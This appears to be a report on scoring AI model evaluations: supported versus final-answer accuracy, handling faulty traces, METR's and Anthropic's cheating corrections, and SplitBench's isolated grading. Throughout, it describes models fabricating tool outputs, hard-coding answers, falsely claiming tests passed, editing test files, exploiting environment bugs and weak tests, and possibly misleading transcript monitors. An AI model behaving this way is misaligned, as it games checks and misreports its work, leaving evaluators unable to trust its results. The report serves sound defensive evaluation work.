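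*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a metric. Final-answer accuracy is appropriate for measuring how often a model reaches the right answer. Most older results use it, so it also allows comparison with them, and two teams with the same answer key should get nearly the same score from the same traces.

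Supported accuracy is more useful when people have no answer key and must rely on the trace, such as when they ask a model a question they can't answer themselves. In the example, 27 of the 150 correct answers have traces that give a reader no good reason to believe the answer. The habits that produced those traces can also produce wrong answers on other problems, with just as little warning to the reader.

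The two scores can rank models differently. Suppose a second model answers 140 of the 200 problems correctly, and 4 of those correct answers have faulty traces. Its final-answer accuracy is 70%, lower than the first model's 75%, but its supported accuracy is 68%, higher than the first model's 61.5%.

With only 200 problems, the second model's higher supported accuracy could easily be due to chance. The AAIMES Network's blog post *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It gives the example of 83 correct answers out of 100, for which the 95% interval is 74–89%. The same calculation gives 55–68% for the first model's supported accuracy and 61–74% for the second's.

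Supported accuracy also depends on how thorough the reviewers are. A team that never re-runs code will miss some fabricated outputs and report a higher score for the same traces. This is a good reason to publish final-answer accuracy as well, but not to drop supported accuracy. NAAIMES warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to measure what software can easily score instead of what they want to know.

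A single combined score would hide these differences. Podivilov and colleagues report separate scores for a coding agent's result and its behaviour, as well as an average of all six scores. Their reviews of 32 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated the result fit for purpose in 11 runs and flagged unreliable validation or reporting in 7, such as a claim that tests had passed when the recorded checks had failed. In an average, good scores elsewhere can offset such a claim.

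Across 15 systems, scores for formal checks, such as tests, had a correlation of only 0.40 with scores for tool use. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that passing tests is a poor substitute for checking how an agent used its tools.

### What to do with a faulty trace

An evaluator can treat a faulty trace with a correct answer in several ways. The last row of the table assumes that the model retries the 27 problems and gives a correct, sound solution to 18.

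| Treatment of the 27 faulty traces | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 150 / 200 | 75% |
| Count them as failures | 123 / 200 | 61.5% |
| Discard them | 123 / 173 | 71.1% |
| Run the problems again | (123 + 18) / 200 | 70.5% |

Counting solutions with fabricated tool outputs as failures is the best default, because the model then gains nothing by inventing a result. But this may understate what the model can do, since a model that wrote a correct loop and made up its output might well have solved the problem if the harness had run the code. The model also loses a point each time reviewers wrongly flag a correct solution.

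Discarding faulty traces is fair only if the model would have done about as well on those problems as on the rest. If the faults occur mainly on hard problems, the remaining set is too easy. The score also depends on whether the reviewers check wrong answers. Suppose they do, and find that 20 of the 50 wrong answers also have faulty traces. Discarding all 47 faulty traces leaves 123 sound solutions out of 153, or 80.4%. This score is higher than the final-answer accuracy, although the reviewers have found more faults.

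The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says in its December 2025 guidance on cheating in evaluations that evaluators may be able to discard the affected samples if violations are rare, but that if violations are common, the scoring system might instead mark those samples as failures automatically. When violations are rare, the choice makes little difference to the score. With two faulty traces instead of 27, the score would be 74% if they counted as failures and 74.7% if the evaluator discarded them.

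Rerunning the problems takes more compute but gives the fairest estimate of ability, provided the evaluator has first fixed whatever caused the fault. If the harness still misses closing code tags, for example, the second run will probably contain fabricated outputs too.

Whichever treatment the evaluator chooses, they should report the number of faulty traces separately so that readers can calculate the score under the alternatives. They should also choose the treatment before seeing the scores, to avoid the temptation to pick the one that gives the result they prefer.

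### Two published scores that depended on the rule

In June 2026, METR (2026) obtained very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol from a single set of runs. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It reflects the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can keep running.

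METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
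| Success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which partly explains the wide interval in the second row.

The range is much larger than in the example with 200 problems because this score is a time horizon rather than a percentage. If 13.5% of traces are faulty, counting them as failures instead of successes can change a percentage by at most 13.5 points. A time horizon has no such limit, and it depends heavily on a few long tasks.

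METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, better detection changed a score much less. The score was for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions, in a run where the model could search the web and run code. Anthropic blocked certain websites to keep the model from finding the answers there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then screened all the transcripts for answers that might have come from pages about the benchmark, people reviewed every transcript it flagged, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong.

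The score was originally 53.1%. An improved detector later flagged three more cases, and Anthropic lowered the score to 53.0%. Three questions out of 2,500 account for 0.12 percentage points, so no reasonable way of scoring them would have changed the result much.

Anthropic also corrected two scores on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that require web searches, and treated the flagged answers differently each time. For its best single-agent result, it marked three answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a system of several agents, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked solutions and reran those problems, and the system still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

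METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies that the task disallows. Anthropic's corrections concern answers or solutions that the model obtained in unintended ways. Neither organization's figures measure fabricated output, and Anthropic's system card discusses misrepresented tool results separately, in its alignment assessment. The figures are still relevant to supported accuracy because fabricated output raises the same question of how to score a result that the model did not obtain legitimately.

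### Grading outside the agent's environment

Grading software can check a boxed answer such as 401 against an answer key without running any code, but re-runs, altered-input tests and coding benchmarks all execute the model's program. If the program runs on a machine that also holds the expected answers or decides the score, it may be able to read or change them, which makes the score no more trustworthy than an output block the model could have written itself.

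*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SplitBench, a system that separates running the tests from judging the results. If the task were to write a function that solves the counting problem for any limit, SplitBench would work as follows.

1. The agent writes the function in its own environment, which then shuts down.
2. SplitBench copies the files that the agent changed into a fresh environment with no network access and no expected answers.
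3. A trusted program outside that environment, called the Oracle, sends in test inputs, such as limits of 15 and 2000.
4. The fresh environment runs the function and returns the results, 6 and 800, without judging them.
5. The Oracle compares these values with the expected answers and decides whether the function passes.

A false report that all tests passed would have no effect, because the Oracle checks only the returned values. Any random test inputs come from a secret seed, so the agent can't predict them even if it knows the grading code. In this example, the procedure also serves as an altered-input test, so a function that always returns 401 would fail.

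Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, to SplitBench. They succeeded with 180 of the 202 tasks, and a typical conversion cost about $10. Many of the other 22 tasks either set a speed target or needed something SplitBench doesn't support, such as a service that keeps running after the agent finishes.

To check whether the converted tasks gave the same grades, solutions from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol were graded with both SplitBench and the original grader. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In another 12, the agent had changed the test files or added broken tests of its own, which affected only the original grader.

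The comparisons cover 175 tasks because a copy of the agent's files was not enough to repeat the original tests for the other five. They also omit seven solutions that SplitBench rejected because of an error in two conversions. If those seven counted as disagreements, agreement would be 98.2%.

Agreement with the original grader doesn't mean either grader is right. Houlamy and colleagues also instructed Claude Opus 5.5 to get passing grades without solving the tasks. Of its 307 completed attempts, 64 passed. None exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself, but 47 passed because the original benchmark's tests were too weak. Those 47 covered 34 tasks, or 19% of those converted. The true number of tasks with weak tests is probably higher, since the model made at most two attempts per task and its safeguards stopped 53 other attempts.

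The original benchmarks have the same weak tests, so a high score on them can include work that doesn't solve the task. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) finds that reading transcripts can expose some benchmark flaws, such as giving an agent access to the correct answers. For other flaws, it recommends combining transcripts with other methods.

SplitBench can't replace a review of the trace, because the Oracle has access to the values the program returned but not to how the program computed them. Houlamy and colleagues suggest that people or automated monitors read the transcripts as well. They advise against letting a monitor change the grade automatically, because the agent writes its own transcript and could mislead the monitor.

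An evaluator can apply the same principle to mathematical problems without adopting SplitBench. The answer key, execution log and grading software should all be on a machine that the model's code can't reach, and each re-run should start in a fresh environment.

### A reporting checklist

Readers need to know how the evaluator obtained a score to interpret it. The table's middle column fills in the checklist for the invented evaluation, and the last column gives published examples.

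| Item | Report for the 200 problems | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool access | Python interpreter, no internet access, at most three programs per problem | Anthropic lists the tools and token limits for its search benchmarks |
| Harness version | Exact versions of the harness, model and grader, with all settings | METR names its task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and the type of harness |
| A run without tools | 128 of 200 correct (64%) | Anthropic reports Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools |
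| Raw logs | Complete logs for 50 problems | The SWE-bench coding benchmark hosts logs of leaderboard submissions, according to CAISI |
| Share of traces checked | All 150 with correct answers; a person read 60 | Anthropic screened all transcripts from Humanity's Last Exam with tools |
| Fault rates by type | Of 150 correct answers: 8% fabricated output, 6% hard-coded, 4% unsupported conclusion | Houlamy and colleagues sort undeserved passes by cause |
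| Exclusions and corrections | No exclusions; score before and after each correction | Anthropic keeps a dated list of changes; METR gives estimates for three scoring rules |

Tool access can differ between evaluators without anyone noticing. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a preferred setup, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted.

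The harness entry should name the company that served the model. NAAIMES points out that the same model can perform differently depending on the provider, and recommends recording the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the evaluation code. The entry should also list any changes to the grader. For example, Anthropic reports that for WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, it replaced GPT-4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in part of the official grader and rewrote the judge's prompt.

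Comparing scores with and without tools shows how much the tools contribute. On FigQA, a test about figures in biology papers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% without tools and 78.3% with a tool for cropping images. If the invented model scored 74% without an interpreter and 75% with one, its programs would have contributed little to its score, even if they looked convincing. A run without tools can also reveal fabrication, as in Transluce's tests of o3.

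Published logs let outsiders find faults that the evaluator missed. According to CAISI, after someone discovered a loophole in SWE-bench, community members used the stored logs to work out how it had affected the leaderboard. But complete logs also reveal the test problems, which may then end up in later models' training data. CAISI suggests publishing logs for a representative subset. NAAIMES recommends keeping all logs, including those of any LLM judge, even if the evaluator does not publish them.

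The evaluator should report the share of traces screened automatically separately from the share read by people. The UK's AI Security Institute increasingly supplements its pass rates with analyses of transcripts, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. The institute and the company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this work, as CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises requiring automated scanners to cite the relevant lines, because they sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript. Publishing those citations would let readers check the fault rates.

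Corrections should cover every score in a comparison. Anthropic re-verified only its best single-agent configuration on BrowseComp, so the other single-agent scores still depend on the older detector. The difference is probably tiny in this case, but if one model's traces go through a better detector than another's, that model can look worse just because more of its faults were found.

Official guidance on these points is incomplete. NAAIMES excludes evaluations of tool-using agents from its scope, although it says its practices also apply to many such evaluations. A more detailed US document was still a draft when CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until the end of March 2026.

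The AAIMES Network would add conflicts of interest to the list. METR discloses that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.
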